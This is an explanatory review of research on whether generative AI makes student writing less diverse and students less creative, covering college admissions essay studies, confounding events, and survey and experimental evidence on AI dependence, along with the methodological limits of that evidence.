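Classroom trials follow a few dozen students whose teachers have planned how they will use AI. Collections of essays written for real purposes cover far more students, who chose for themselves whether to use AI. In the largest collection, college application essays written after ChatGPT's release used more varied words, but their ideas were more alike. Experiments suggest that AI can cause this pattern. But the essays show only what applicants submitted, so they are weak evidence about whether applicants have fewer ideas of their own.

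### Personal statements by 372,793 applicants

*The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, by Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, compares personal statements from 372,793 applicants to four US universities, written before and after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A personal statement is a short essay in which applicants describe themselves, often through an experience they had. The researchers call the comparison a natural experiment because an outside event, rather than a researcher, determined who could use ChatGPT.

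They measured diversity at three levels: how varied the words were, how much the ideas in an essay's sentences differed from each other, and how much each essay differed from the others.

Two invented passages show how these measures can give different results. "Adversity made me resilient. Hardship forged my determination. Every setback strengthened my resolve" hardly repeats a word, but all three sentences make the same point. If thousands of other applicants also wrote about resilience, it would score low for distinctiveness as well. "I burned the rice. My uncle ate the rice anyway. My uncle drives a bus at night" repeats several words, but each sentence adds something new.

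After ChatGPT's release, the essays became more like the first passage. Their words became more diverse, but their ideas became less diverse, both within each essay and across essays. Adam Green, the neuroscientist who leads the research team, told Design Observer (2026) that "suddenly everyone's life got a lot more similar."

The pattern held as the study grew from 83,160 applicants in the first version of the paper, *Impersonal Statements*, to more than four times as many in the final one. A fluke at one university is therefore unlikely to explain it.

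With this many applicants, however, a change can be almost certainly real and still be too small to matter much to a teacher. If half of the essays came from each period, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of only about d = 0.01. With a difference that small, the average later essay would score above 50.4% of the earlier ones, and no reader would notice.

### Why the later essays seemed more creative

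Raters judged the later essays more creative, although the ideas in them were more alike. Moon and colleagues explain this with a mediation analysis, which splits an overall change into the parts that run through different causes. In simplified form:

change in rating = (change in word variety × its weight) + (change in idea variety × its weight)

The researchers found that the gain in the rating from more varied words outweighed the loss from less varied ideas. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that word variety rises by 0.3 standard deviations and has a weight of 0.5 in the rating, while idea variety falls by 0.3 standard deviations and has a weight of 0.2. The rating then rises by 0.15 − 0.06 = 0.09.

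According to an opinion piece in the Greek newspaper To Vima, word variety was the strongest predictor of experts' creativity ratings. The researchers also trained an AI rater on the experts' ratings, and it learned the same preference. Word variety still outweighed the loss of idea variety when human and AI raters considered many essays together, so judging essays one at a time doesn't fully explain the result.

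The explanation is plausible, but mediation analysis relies on correlations. Essays with a rich vocabulary may also have fewer errors and a clearer structure, and raters may have been responding to those. A stronger test would keep an essay's ideas and change only its words.

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) examined nearly 7,500 applications to a master's program in public policy at a large American university, from three admissions cycles before ChatGPT and three after. Essays became considerably better after ChatGPT, especially those by international applicants, but applicants whose essays appeared to be AI-written seemed to be penalized. Admissions decisions don't measure creativity directly, and an officer who suspects AI may reject an essay that would have seemed original from a trusted writer.

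### What AI does to an essay

Moon and colleagues added three controlled experiments because a comparison of two periods can't establish that AI caused the change. Some participants were applicants from the main study. To Vima describes experiments in which students uploaded admissions essays from before 2022 and used AI either to revise them or to write new ones. Both uses of AI made the wording more varied but the ideas less varied and less distinctive. Revised essays were more distinctive than newly generated ones.

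This is the study's best evidence that AI is responsible. The original essays predate ChatGPT, so changes in who applied or what universities asked can't explain how the new versions differed from them.

The experiments also suggest a mechanism. Varied words tended to go with varied ideas in human writing, but this link was weaker or even reversed in AI writing. Teachers therefore have less reason than before to take a rich vocabulary as a sign of original thought.

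Other researchers disagree about how much AI changes the content of a text. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) analyzed over 880,000 texts in several fields. When language models rewrote texts, the core content survived, but the style became more uniform and the variance in writing complexity fell by 21–50%. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect on meaning. In that study, language models revised essays written in 2021, using human feedback on the essays. Even when asked only to correct grammar, the models changed the essays' meaning, and they shifted different essays in much the same direction. Human revisions changed the essays less and in more varied ways.

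These findings conflict less than they seem to. A rewritten essay can keep its main point but lose details like the burnt rice and the uncle's bus. Abdulhai and colleagues also used embeddings, which partly reflect style, so some of the shift in "meaning" they measured may be a shift in tone. But they found a clear change in content in a separate experiment, where extensive AI use led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side on the question.

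### Different prompts, different losses

The effect of AI revision depends on what the writer asks for. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini revise each of 1,375 student essays on car-free cities or the US Electoral College in three ways. They also had it write 1,375 essays from scratch, for a total of 6,875 including the originals. For the first revision, they asked the model simply to improve the essay. For the second, they asked for a stronger argument, counterarguments with rebuttals, and better links between paragraphs. For the third, they told it to rewrite the essay in its own way.

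The researchers then had GPT-5 score six features of each essay's structure and compared how widely the scores varied. AI revision improved quality but made the essays much more alike in how they held together. The variance on that feature fell by 70–78%, so the standard deviation fell by roughly half. The number of perspectives in an essay varied more after revision. Depth of argument became more uniform or more varied depending on the prompt, and more specific instructions produced more variety.

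Inoshita and colleagues conclude that homogenization depends on how people use AI and is not built into it. Their results support this for structure, but essays with different structures can still contain the same ideas. Thirty essays could differ widely in depth of argument and all defend the Electoral College on the same grounds. The researchers also point out that greater similarity can be an improvement. For example, students lose little if their essays become more alike because all of them are easy to follow.

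No student chose a prompt or decided which changes to accept. A real student might reject half of the model's suggestions or accept them all without reading them. A language model also did the scoring, and such models can score AI-written text too highly. The researchers reduced this problem by focusing on the spread of the scores rather than their level.

### How quickly new ideas run out

In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Homogenizing effect of large language models (LLMs) on creative diversity*, Moon, Green and Kushlev analyzed 2,200 college admissions essays and measured how many new ideas each additional essay contributed. They call this the diversity growth rate.

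For example, suppose every essay contains ten ideas, each new human essay repeats five ideas from earlier human essays, and each new AI essay repeats nine from earlier AI essays. Ten human essays then contain 10 + 9 × 5 = 55 different ideas, and ten AI essays contain 10 + 9 × 1 = 19. With 100 essays of each kind, the totals are 505 and 109. The human essays therefore contain about three times as many different ideas as the AI essays when there are ten of each, and almost five times as many when there are 100.

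The real essays followed a similar pattern, with each additional human essay contributing more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. The difference grew with the number of essays, and changing the prompts and the model's settings did not remove it. In DT Next's *What 370,000 college essays tell us about AI's effects on creativity*, a reprint of a New York Times essay, Rebecca Winthrop of Brookings writes that human essays offered "up to eight times more new ideas," apparently referring to this study. No single multiple describes the difference, because it depends on how many essays are compared.

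An admissions officer who reads thousands of essays would notice this more than a teacher who reads thirty. But the study compared essays written by people with essays written by a chatbot alone. Students who use a chatbot can give it their own memories and edit what it writes, so their essays should fall between the two.

### Who used AI, and how much

Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, estimated AI use in 81,663 applications to a selective US university from 2020 to 2024. They used fee waivers, which the university grants for financial need, to identify lower-income applicants. To estimate AI use, they compared the wording of each essay with essays from before ChatGPT and with essays they had GPT-4o write:

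essay's wording = (1 − α) × human pattern + α × AI pattern

The α scale runs from 0, for wording that looks entirely human, to 1, for wording that looks entirely like AI's. Estimated AI use rose sharply in 2024, with the largest increase among lower-income applicants. Lee and colleagues suggest that AI may be replacing the tutors and essay coaches that wealthier families can pay for.

Higher estimated AI use was associated with a lower predicted chance of admission, especially for lower-income applicants, even after controlling for grades, test scores and style. This doesn't show that using AI hurt their chances, because applicants who used it may have had weaker applications in ways the data didn't capture.

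Most of the estimates were low. Lee and colleagues divided applicants with any detectable AI use into three equal groups, and the "high" group started at an α of 0.13. Either students wrote most of their essays themselves, or they edited AI's text enough to disguise it. The method also can't detect borrowed ideas, so an applicant who took a topic from ChatGPT but wrote every sentence alone would probably score 0.

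Applicants who use little or no AI also dilute any average effect. If 30% of applicants had AI write their essays, only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of essay pairs would consist of two AI-written essays, so a small rise in average similarity could reflect a large rise among AI users.

Lee and colleagues also found that applicants' essays became more alike in surface features such as vocabulary, even though the words they used became more diverse. Both can happen if applicants with a plain vocabulary now submit essays with a rich one, because the average essay then uses more varied words and the gap between applicants shrinks.

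Other student work also shows signs of AI use. *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers* (2025) found that answers in online courses grew from an average of 150 tokens (words or parts of words) before ChatGPT to 230 at least a year after it, with a jump around March 2023. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Mak and Walasek in which words associated with ChatGPT, such as "delve" and "crucial," became much more common in student reports between 2023 and 2024. *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI* (Gross, Shvadron and Zhang, 2026) detected AI writing in 29% of US science and engineering dissertations filed in 2026 and in none from before 2023. Fewer than 5% of the 2026 dissertations disclosed any AI use. These studies show that AI use in student writing is widespread,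 but none of these measures counts the ideas in that writing.

### ChatGPT was not the only change

In June 2023, the US Supreme Court ruled that colleges could not consider race as such in admissions, but applicants could still write about how race had affected them. Scholastic Upfront's *Should A.I. Write Your College Essays* reported that some colleges then hoped to rely more on essay questions about upbringing, identity and community.

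The ruling's effect is hard to separate from ChatGPT's because the first full admissions cycle with ChatGPT was also the first after the ruling. ChatGPT came out only a month before the January 2023 application deadline at the university Lee and colleagues studied, so they count that year's essays as pre-ChatGPT.

The second version of Moon's paper, *Impersonal Statements*, reports that checks ruled out earlier trends and effects of the pandemic. The researchers examined whether the essays were already changing before ChatGPT. This check is useful, but a steady trend up to 2022 can't rule out another cause that arrived in 2023.

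The ruling could have made essays more alike, if applicants felt they should write about identity and settled on similar themes, or more varied, if they described backgrounds they had previously left out. *You Don't Want to Go Too Deep*, a conference paper based on more than eighty interviews with applicants, notes that researchers know little about how applicants responded.

This matters most for one of the study's more worrying results. *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, another version of the paper, reports particularly large changes among racial and linguistic minority applicants. AI is a natural explanation for applicants who grew up speaking another language, because it can polish their English. But the ruling is a serious alternative explanation for racial minorities, since it probably changed what they had reason to write about more than it did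 for others.

The mix of applicants also changed. Many universities stopped requiring test scores during the pandemic, and Lee and colleagues think this probably explains why admission rates for richer and poorer applicants diverged in 2022, before ChatGPT could have affected them. If new kinds of applicants write different kinds of essays, the average essay changes even if no individual writes differently. Later comparisons will also be complicated by changes to the essay questions. More than a dozen colleges had removed or edited diversity-related questions by November 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Are diversity essays disappearing from admissions* (2025).

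A simple before-and-after comparison can make an earlier trend look like an effect of AI. *How Did Writing Change At CHI* (2026) examined 44 years of published papers from a major conference on human-computer interaction. Papers from 2021 to 2025 shared about a tenth more of their four-word phrases than papers from the preceding decade, but the rise began three conferences before any author could have used ChatGPT.

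The same study found that vocabulary had become more varied, and argues that this contradicts the claim that AI shrinks linguistic diversity. This finding doesn't contradict Moon's results, because the admissions essays also used more varied words. Measures of vocabulary and phrasing can't show whether the papers' ideas became more alike, which is the question here.

AI probably explains a good part of the change in the admissions essays, because the experiments reproduced the same unusual combination of more varied words and less varied ideas. There is no obvious reason why the ruling would have led students to use more varied words. It is uncertain how much of the convergence in ideas is due to AI.

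### Do the essays show how students think?

Winthrop draws a stronger conclusion than the essays can support. She writes that AI constricts people's ability to generate original and useful ideas, and that this seems especially true of students. But an applicant could think of five unusual topics and choose the chatbot's safer one because a college place is at stake. Another could write about the burnt rice and let a chatbot revise it into an essay about resilience. Their essays would become more alike even though neither had lost any ability.

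Green distinguishes creative products from the process of creating. He told The Ringer (*What 400,000 Essays Reveal About AI and Creativity*, 2026) that the process involves searching one's own network of meanings with a goal in mind. Essays are products, and since ChatGPT's release they have become less reliable evidence of that search.

Application essays were never a perfect guide to their writers. *The topography of thought*, which used them to study how students think, acknowledges that parents, teachers and paid counselors may shape the essays. Still, Kibum Moon told The Hoya, in *Lab Spotlight Green Lab Explores Benefits of Creativity, Impacts of AI*, that creativity scores from half a million essays helped predict later academic success beyond what standardized tests could. Researchers could check whether the scores predict success as well for students who applied after 2022. If they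 don't, the essays probably reveal less about the people who submitted them than they used to.

Winthrop is more convincing when she argues, much as Kelly and Burkell do, that brainstorming is part of the work of writing. *Given permission to use AI, most college students show surprising restraint* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study of writing classes in which students mostly used AI for brainstorming and research, and seldom had it write whole essays. If such students were losing practice at finding ideas, their essays wouldn't show it, because they would look the same as those of students who can find ideas well but prefer to use AI.

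### No repeated test of creative thinking

A better way to find out would be to have similar groups of students take the same test without AI, before and after ChatGPT's release. The most promising baseline is PISA 2022, the first round of the OECD's international survey of 15-year-olds to test creative thinking. Students wrote short texts, made visual designs and proposed solutions to social and scientific problems. They earned credit for ideas that differed from one another or from most other students' answers. Nearly all the testing took place before ChatGPT came out.

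The OECD has not repeated the test. Each round of PISA has a different additional subject, which in 2025 was learning in the digital world. As of December 2026, no other national or international test seems to have measured the creative thinking of comparable groups of students before and after ChatGPT's release. Test scores therefore can't show whether students in general have become less creative.

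Even a clear fall would need careful interpretation. In 2011, the psychologist Kyung Hee Kim reported that Americans' scores on the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, a widely used set of creativity tests, had been falling since 1990, a decline that generative AI can't have caused. If the OECD does repeat its test, the most informative comparison would be between countries or schools where students took up AI early and those where they did so later.

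## Surveys of students who rely on AI

Many claims about AI's effect on students' creativity rest on questionnaires, because nobody has repeated a creativity test on comparable groups of students. Some researchers ask students whether AI has made them more or less creative, and their answers differ. Others measure how much students depend on AI and how creative they believe they are, then check whether the two are correlated. Students who depend more on AI usually rate themselves as somewhat less creative, but in studies that ask about creativity with AI's help, they tend to rate themselves as more creative. Neither kind of survey can show that AI caused the difference.

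### What students think AI has done to them

Fan and Liu (2026) surveyed 915 humanities and social science students in January 2025 for *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on academic development of Chinese students*. About 80% were women, and nearly half were studying education. The table shows how the students thought AI had affected them.

| Effect of AI on | Improved | Little or no change | Declined |
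|---|---|---|---|
| Learning efficiency | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| Academic performance | 79% | 18% | 3% |
| Motivation to learn | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Creativity | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| Independent thinking | 56% | 18% | 26% |

Most students thought AI had made them more creative, but a fifth thought it had made them less creative. Almost all said it made them more efficient, but a quarter said it had weakened their independent thinking. Arts students were the most positive about creativity, with 73% seeing an improvement, compared with just over half of education and law students.

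Students who had used generative AI for more than three years reported the largest gains in creativity. That result is hard to believe because ChatGPT had been out for only a little over two years. These students may have misremembered when they started or counted other software. People who find a tool unhelpful also tend to stop using it, so long-term users usually speak well of it.

A more basic problem is that students can't observe how creative they would have been without AI. A third-year student who has better ideas than she did in her first year may credit ChatGPT with what she learned from two years of seminars. Fan and Liu also suggest that students may call their AI-assisted work creative because it is polished, even if few of the ideas were theirs.

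Design students at the Politecnico di Milano were less positive. Broadbent (2026) surveyed them in autumn 2025 for *A study of GenAI usage by Design Students*. Of the 219 who responded to the statement "I feel that I am less creative since I started using AI," 31% agreed, 40% disagreed and 29% did neither. Broadbent concludes that heavy use does not affect students' perception of their creativity. This seems too reassuring, since nearly a third of respondents felt less creative since they started using AI.

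The 31% in Milan and the 20% in China aren't comparable, because the questions differed. The Chinese students could report a gain or a loss in creativity, while the Milan students could only agree or disagree that they had become less creative. Those who disagreed may have felt more creative or the same. People's tendency to agree with survey statements could also have raised the Milan figure.

The Milan students' sense of ownership depended on what they used AI for. About 71% felt they kept ownership of a project when AI checked for anything they had missed, 56% when it only got them started, and 43% when it did tasks they didn't care about. More than half said that wanting to do the work themselves discouraged them "a lot" or "a great deal" from using AI. Some much larger surveys cover students' use of AI but not its effects. In one that Broadbent describes, 57% of 6,639 graduating seniors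 at UCLA had used AI to brainstorm for writing or presentations, but that doesn't show whether they thought it had changed their creativity.

### High school students who write with AI

Surveys can also ask about AI use and creativity separately, rather than asking students to connect them. Raichura, Hadjikhani and Elkin did this in *PRISM* with 246 students at a large public high school in California. Students rated how often they used AI for tasks such as brainstorming and drafting, and how creative they felt in their school writing.

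Students who used AI more rated themselves less creative (r = −0.30). The correlation *r* runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relationship. Here, a student whose AI use is one standard deviation above average will typically rate their creativity 0.30 standard deviations below average, which is higher than the ratings of about 38% of students. The link was only slightly weaker after the researchers accounted for grade level, gender, self-rated writing ability, workload and how the school handled AI.

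A computer analysis also sorted the students into three groups. On average, the 76 students who hardly used AI rated their creativity at 4.1 out of 5, the 86 moderate users at 4.2, and the 84 heaviest users at 3.0. The analysis used these ratings to form the groups, so the groups were bound to differ in creativity, and the results are only weak evidence that moderate use does no harm.

Among the high school students, heavier AI users were more likely to feel that AI-assisted assignments were still their own work (r = 0.45). In the experiment by Qin and colleagues, by contrast, people who had GPT-4 from the start felt less ownership. The high school result may mostly reflect how students' views on authorship affect their use of AI, rather than how AI changes their feelings, since a student who thinks an AI-assisted essay isn't really hers has a good reason not to use AI.

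The study was part of a high school psychology course, covered one school, and measured creativity with only three questions. It is still useful because most other evidence comes from universities.

### Dependence scores and creativity scores

Other researchers measure dependence on AI rather than frequency of use. The largest of these studies, *AI Dependence and Self-Reported Creativity Among Chinese College Students* (Hou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), found a weak negative correlation between dependence and creativity. *The relationship between dependence on artificial intelligence and creative thinking dispositions* (Yavuz, Karahüseyinoglu and Kirdemir, 2026) found a stronger negative correlation among graduate students in sport sciences. Two more studies of Chinese students found negative links: *The Impact of Generative AI Dependence on University Students' Creativity* (Yuan, Liu and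 Yang, 2026) and *Generative AI as an External Cognitive Tool* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

Gu, by contrast, found a strong positive correlation between reliance on AI and creativity among sports undergraduates. Yin, Jin and Yang (2026), in *Evolution of University Students’ AI Dependency and Creativity*, also found a positive correlation when they combined four rounds of surveys.

| Study | Students | Dependence questions | Creativity questions | Link |
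|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | 5,764 at 37 Chinese universities | Anxiety without AI, failed attempts to cut down | General habits, such as asking unusual questions | −0.17 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 142 at one Chinese university | Depending on AI for study and research | Finding new uses and solutions | −0.20 |
| Yavuz and colleagues | 286 graduate students in Türkiye | Trust in AI and reliance on it | Traits such as curiosity, courage and self-discipline | −0.33 |
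| Li and colleagues | 936 at six Chinese universities | Asking AI first, taking basic ideas from it | Original questions and ideas in academic work | −0.39 |
| Gu | 453 at three Chinese universities | Reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative use | New ideas "with the help of generative AI" | 0.68 |
| Yin and colleagues | 788 at one Chinese university | Over-reliance and excessive trust | Ideas developed with AI | 0.32 |

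The figures are simple correlations, except the one from Li and colleagues, which is adjusted for how much students use AI, their AI literacy and their background.

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the creativity questions in both studies with a positive link were about creativity with AI. A student who can't plan a training session without ChatGPT could truthfully agree that it helps him find new ways to reach his goals, and also say truthfully on another questionnaire that he has few original ideas of his own. Students can feel more creative with AI while feeling less creative without it, much as AI can improve their work without improving their ability.

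### Scales that build in part of the answer

The surveys' questions about dependence differ as much as their questions about creativity. Gu defines dependence as excessive reliance, but only four of the 16 statements on the scale describe thoughtless use, such as copying AI's answers without changing them. The other 12 describe reflective, cautious or collaborative use, such as critically evaluating what AI produces.

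Suppose one student strongly agrees (5) with those 12 statements and strongly disagrees (1) with the four about thoughtless use. Her average is (12 × 5 + 4 × 1)/16 = 4. A student who copies everything and never checks it gives the opposite answers and averages (12 × 1 + 4 × 5)/16 = 2, so the careful student looks twice as dependent. Gu's analysis weighted the four kinds of use instead of averaging them, but all four still raised the dependence score. The positive correlation could largely mean that students who use AI thoughtfully feel creative when they use it.

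Li and colleagues used a scale with the opposite problem. One part covers "weakened independent thinking," and one of its statements is about often relying on AI for the basic ideas of assignments. Students who agree with that statement have already said that many of their ideas come from AI, so they would be unlikely to rate themselves highly for original academic ideas. Some of the negative link is therefore probably built into the questions.

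Yavuz and colleagues measured creative dispositions with a scale that covers resilience and self-discipline as well as having ideas. Dependence on AI was most strongly linked to low resilience (−0.42) and low self-discipline (−0.33). Its link with novelty seeking, which seems closer to creativity, was weaker (−0.26). Low self-discipline may lead students to rely on AI, rather than result from it. The study also covered more than generative AI, since 14% of the students mostly used personal assistants such as Siri.

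Hou and colleagues measured dependence with a scale that other researchers had adapted from one for smartphone addiction. Students averaged 1.78 on a scale from 1 to 4, so few seem to have been dependent in this sense. A student who has ChatGPT write every essay but feels no anxiety without it could score low. The sample is large enough that the correlation of −0.17 is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the scale measures compulsive use of AI more than delegating schoolwork to it.

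### Using AI often and depending on it

Li and colleagues measured how much students used AI as well as how dependent they were. Students who used AI more also tended to be more dependent on it (0.36), and dependence went with lower creativity (−0.39). But among students who were equally dependent, those who used AI more rated themselves as more creative (0.18). The overall link between use and creativity is the sum of the two routes:

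net link = 0.18 + (0.36 × −0.39) = 0.18 − 0.14 = 0.04

Students who used AI heavily therefore rated themselves about as creative as those who used it little. A simpler version of the analysis gave larger figures for both routes, 0.35 and −0.28, which again nearly cancel out. The exact sizes are uncertain, but these results are a good reason not to treat heavy use as a sign of lost creativity.

The link between use and dependence was also much weaker among students who said they knew how to check AI's answers, write prompts and learn independently. It was 0.52 for students with low AI literacy and 0.16 for those with high literacy. This might mean that training in AI literacy would prevent dependence, or that independent students get high literacy scores because part of the scale is about learning independently.

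### Four rounds of surveys in one year

Yin and colleagues surveyed students at a university in eastern China in January, April, October and December 2025, while AI use was spreading quickly after DeepSeek's chatbot became popular. Students rated their AI-assisted creativity lower in every later round than in January. On a five-point scale, the gap grew from 0.39 points in April to 0.55 in December, with effect sizes from −0.61 to −0.95.

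These differences are large, but they don't show that any student became less creative, because each round surveyed different people. In December, 69% were first-year students. In October, nearly a third were postgraduates, and in January, none were studying science. The drop hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for gender, year of study and subject, but they could not adjust for enthusiasm for AI. Only AI users could take part, so the January group may have included a larger share of keen early adopters, and the later groups more people who used AI because others did.

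The creativity questions were also about working with AI, so lower scores could mean that students had become less impressed with AI. That would fit the interviews, in which 20 students described early excitement, then disappointment when AI gave them false information. In their own checks, the researchers also found signs that students in different rounds used the rating scale somewhat differently.

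Dependence on AI did not rise as students' creativity fell, so growing dependence probably does not explain the decline. Dependence scores were slightly lower in the later rounds, although this difference was not reliable. After the researchers accounted for students' reasons for using AI, the link between dependence and creativity was 0.18 in January, 0.06 in April, 0.17 in October and −0.03 in December. Only the October figure was statistically significant, probably because more students took part that month, since January's estimate was just as large.

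### Critical thinking as a possible link

Yuan and colleagues tried to explain how dependence on AI might reduce creativity. They surveyed 142 students (average age 24) at Qufu Normal University in Shandong. The students rated three statements about their dependence on AI, six about their creativity and 17 about their critical thinking, such as how analytical, open-minded and systematic they were.

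Dependence on AI correlated at −0.20 with creativity and −0.44 with critical thinking. Critical thinking correlated at 0.50 with creativity. After the researchers accounted for critical thinking, the link between dependence and creativity was no longer significant. They concluded that dependence lowers creativity entirely by weakening critical thinking (full mediation).

The correlations fit this explanation well. If dependence affects creativity only through critical thinking, the expected correlation between dependence and creativity is:

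−0.44 × 0.50 = −0.22

The predicted correlation, −0.44 × 0.50 = −0.22, is very close to the −0.20 the researchers found, but other explanations predict the same number. Perhaps students who think critically are more creative and also see less reason to lean on AI, in which case AI affects neither ability. Or perhaps creative students enjoy working on ideas, become better critical thinkers as a result and so need AI less. A mediation model calculates how large each step would be if the researchers had the order right, but these three correlations can't show which order is right.

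Mediation results can also depend on which other variables the model includes. Hou and colleagues tested whether dependence on AI was linked to creativity through four reasons for using it: escape, company, practical help and entertainment. In a simple model, the indirect link through practical help was slightly positive and the one through company slightly negative. Both signs reversed when they added AI literacy, while the links through escape (negative) and entertainment (positive) kept their direction. Hou and colleagues sensibly warn against reading much into the reversals.

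### An experiment that told students to copy

Yuan and colleagues ran two experiments to test the direction of the effect. In the first, they randomly assigned 132 students to a "high dependence" or a "low dependence" group. The high-dependence group had to use ChatGPT's answers for a calculation, a summary and a translation, and the instructions described those answers as "optimal." The low-dependence group did the same tasks without any tools.

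Both groups then used ChatGPT in a "creative competition" to think of new uses for a tennis racket and a water pipe. The researchers told the high-dependence group to adopt ChatGPT's ideas directly, and the low-dependence group to use ChatGPT only as a reference and complete their answers themselves. Three raters who did not know which group each student was in scored the answers for novelty, appropriateness and fluency. The low-dependence group averaged 5.20 out of 7 and the high-dependence group 4.78 (d = 0.70).

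Random assignment rules out the possibility that less creative students chose to depend on AI. But students in the high-dependence group submitted ChatGPT's ideas because the researchers told them to, not because they had come to depend on it. Their scores therefore partly reflect the creativity of ChatGPT's ideas, and a difference between the groups doesn't show that using ChatGPT made anyone less creative.

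The d of 0.70 therefore measures the difference between two instructions for using ChatGPT. It suggests that students who add their own thinking can improve on ChatGPT's ideas. This depends on the task and the scoring, since students in the experiment by Mei and colleagues scored highest when they relied entirely on ChatGPT. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check the quality of ChatGPT's ideas. Unlike the experiments that take AI away, their study also didn't test anyone without AI afterward.

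The result for critical thinking is also strange. The instructions changed students' reported dependence by 0.60 standard deviations but their reported critical thinking by 1.37 standard deviations. A few tasks with ChatGPT are very unlikely to change how analytical or open-minded someone is by that much. Students may have been describing how the researchers had just told them to work, or giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that students may have guessed the purpose of the study.

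### The gap that critical thinking didn't explain

In the second experiment, 160 students made a series of decisions with investment advice from an AI. The researchers encouraged half of them to trust the advice fully and told the other half to use their own judgment. Within each half, some students then read and rated five statements saying that results matter more than the process, and the others rated statements saying that the process matters more. Finally, everyone did the same creativity task as in the first experiment.

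| Statements students read | Dependence group | Creativity (out of 7) | Critical thinking (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results matter more | Low | 4.52 | 3.43 |
| Results matter more | High | 2.99 | 3.16 |
| Process matters more | Low | 5.55 | 3.53 |
| Process matters more | High | 4.40 | 3.61 |

Yuan and colleagues argue that focusing on the process protects students' creativity by protecting their critical thinking. Among students who read that the process matters more, the high- and low-dependence groups did not differ significantly in critical thinking, but the high-dependence group still scored 1.15 points lower on creativity. Critical thinking therefore can't explain that gap.

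The route through critical thinking also explains little of the gap among the other students, accounting for 0.18 points of a difference of about 1.5, or roughly an eighth. Most of the effect must come from something else, and the obvious candidate is again what students handed in. If the creativity task came with the same instructions as before, the high-dependence group was again submitting ChatGPT's ideas.

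The effects are also implausibly large. Among students who read that the process matters more, the dependence groups differed by d = 5.09, so almost everyone in the low-dependence group outscored almost everyone in the high-dependence group. Advice about investments is very unlikely to change people's creativity that much. The results support only a claim about following instructions to adopt AI's answers, which is narrower than Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that AI dependence harms creativity.

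### Trust and reflection among STEM students

*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. It didn't measure creativity, but its results are relevant to the same explanation. Students who trusted AI more used it more routinely (0.64). Those who used it more reported monitoring and questioning their own understanding less often (−0.66), thinking less critically (−0.41) and feeling somewhat less need to understand why things work (−0.21).

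The students most prone to this pattern were keen on technology, comfortable with risk and confident with computers. Previous experience with AI didn't protect students from it. The researchers suggest a cycle in which routine use weakens intellectual habits and weaker habits lead to more use, but they state that their survey shows associations, not causes. A student who has never cared why a formula works has less reason not to ask a chatbot for the answer, so the cycle could start with the student's existing habits.

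The critical-thinking account roughly predicts that a standard deviation more AI use should lower creativity by about 0.2 standard deviations. This assumes that routine use reduces critical thinking by 0.41 standard deviations, as in this survey, and that critical thinking affects creativity by 0.50, as in the survey by Yuan and colleagues (0.41 × 0.50 ≈ 0.2). Li and colleagues instead found that more AI use went with slightly higher creativity, a net link of 0.04. The comparison is loose because the students and scales differ, and because Li and colleagues held AI literacy constant, which could hide some of an effect on critical thinking. But if heavy use reliably reduced creativity by weakening critical thinking, their 936 students should probably have shown some sign of it.

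### Other reasons for a correlation

Even when dependence and creativity are measured well, a correlation between them could arise because less creative students come to depend on AI. A student who has no ideas for an essay has more reason to open ChatGPT than a classmate who has three. Over a year, the first student will use AI more and may come to depend on it, and a survey will then find that dependent students are less creative. Li and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. The effect could also go both ways, with students turning to AI because they lack ideas and then getting less practice at coming up with them.

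Another factor, such as depression, could affect both scores. The escape questions that Hou and colleagues asked included one about using AI to get away from family, friends or other problems. A depressed student may use AI this way and may also feel incapable of original work, and taking away the chatbot would not cure the depression.

The survey method can also produce correlations, because the same person answers all the questions in one sitting. If students' mood that day correlates at 0.4 with their creativity ratings and −0.4 with their dependence ratings, the two ratings will correlate at 0.4 × −0.4 = −0.16 even if dependence and creativity are unrelated. That is almost exactly the correlation Hou and colleagues reported.

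This bias can shift the correlation in either direction. Students who want to seem capable will rate themselves high on creativity and low on dependence, which makes the correlation more negative, while a tendency to agree with every statement makes it more positive. This tendency to agree may have affected Gu's results, since students who agreed that they copied AI's answers unchanged also tended to score higher on a scale that was mostly about using AI carefully.

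Researchers often check for this bias with Harman's test, which measures how much of the variation in all the answers a single factor accounts for. A study fails if that share is large, often 40% or more. The share was 24% for Hou and colleagues, 32% for Li and colleagues and 39% for Yin and colleagues, so all three passed. But in the example, mood produces the whole correlation while accounting for only 0.4², or 16%, of the variation in each score. Li and colleagues also ran stricter checks but don't claim to have ruled out the bias.

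In the survey by Hou and colleagues, self-rated AI literacy correlated with self-rated creativity at 0.43, much more strongly than dependence on AI did. The literacy questions included whether students could tell smart devices from other devices, which has no obvious connection to having original ideas. Some students probably rate themselves highly in general, which would raise the correlation.

A better survey would follow the same students over time and test their creativity without AI instead of asking them to rate it. Researchers could then see whether students who became more dependent on AI between September and May lost ground to classmates who didn't. Li and colleagues also recommend collecting records of what students ask AI to do, which would help distinguish students who ask for objections to their own ideas from those who ask AI to supply the ideas. Such a study still couldn't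 rule out every other cause. For example, a student who becomes depressed might start relying on AI and have fewer ideas at the same time.
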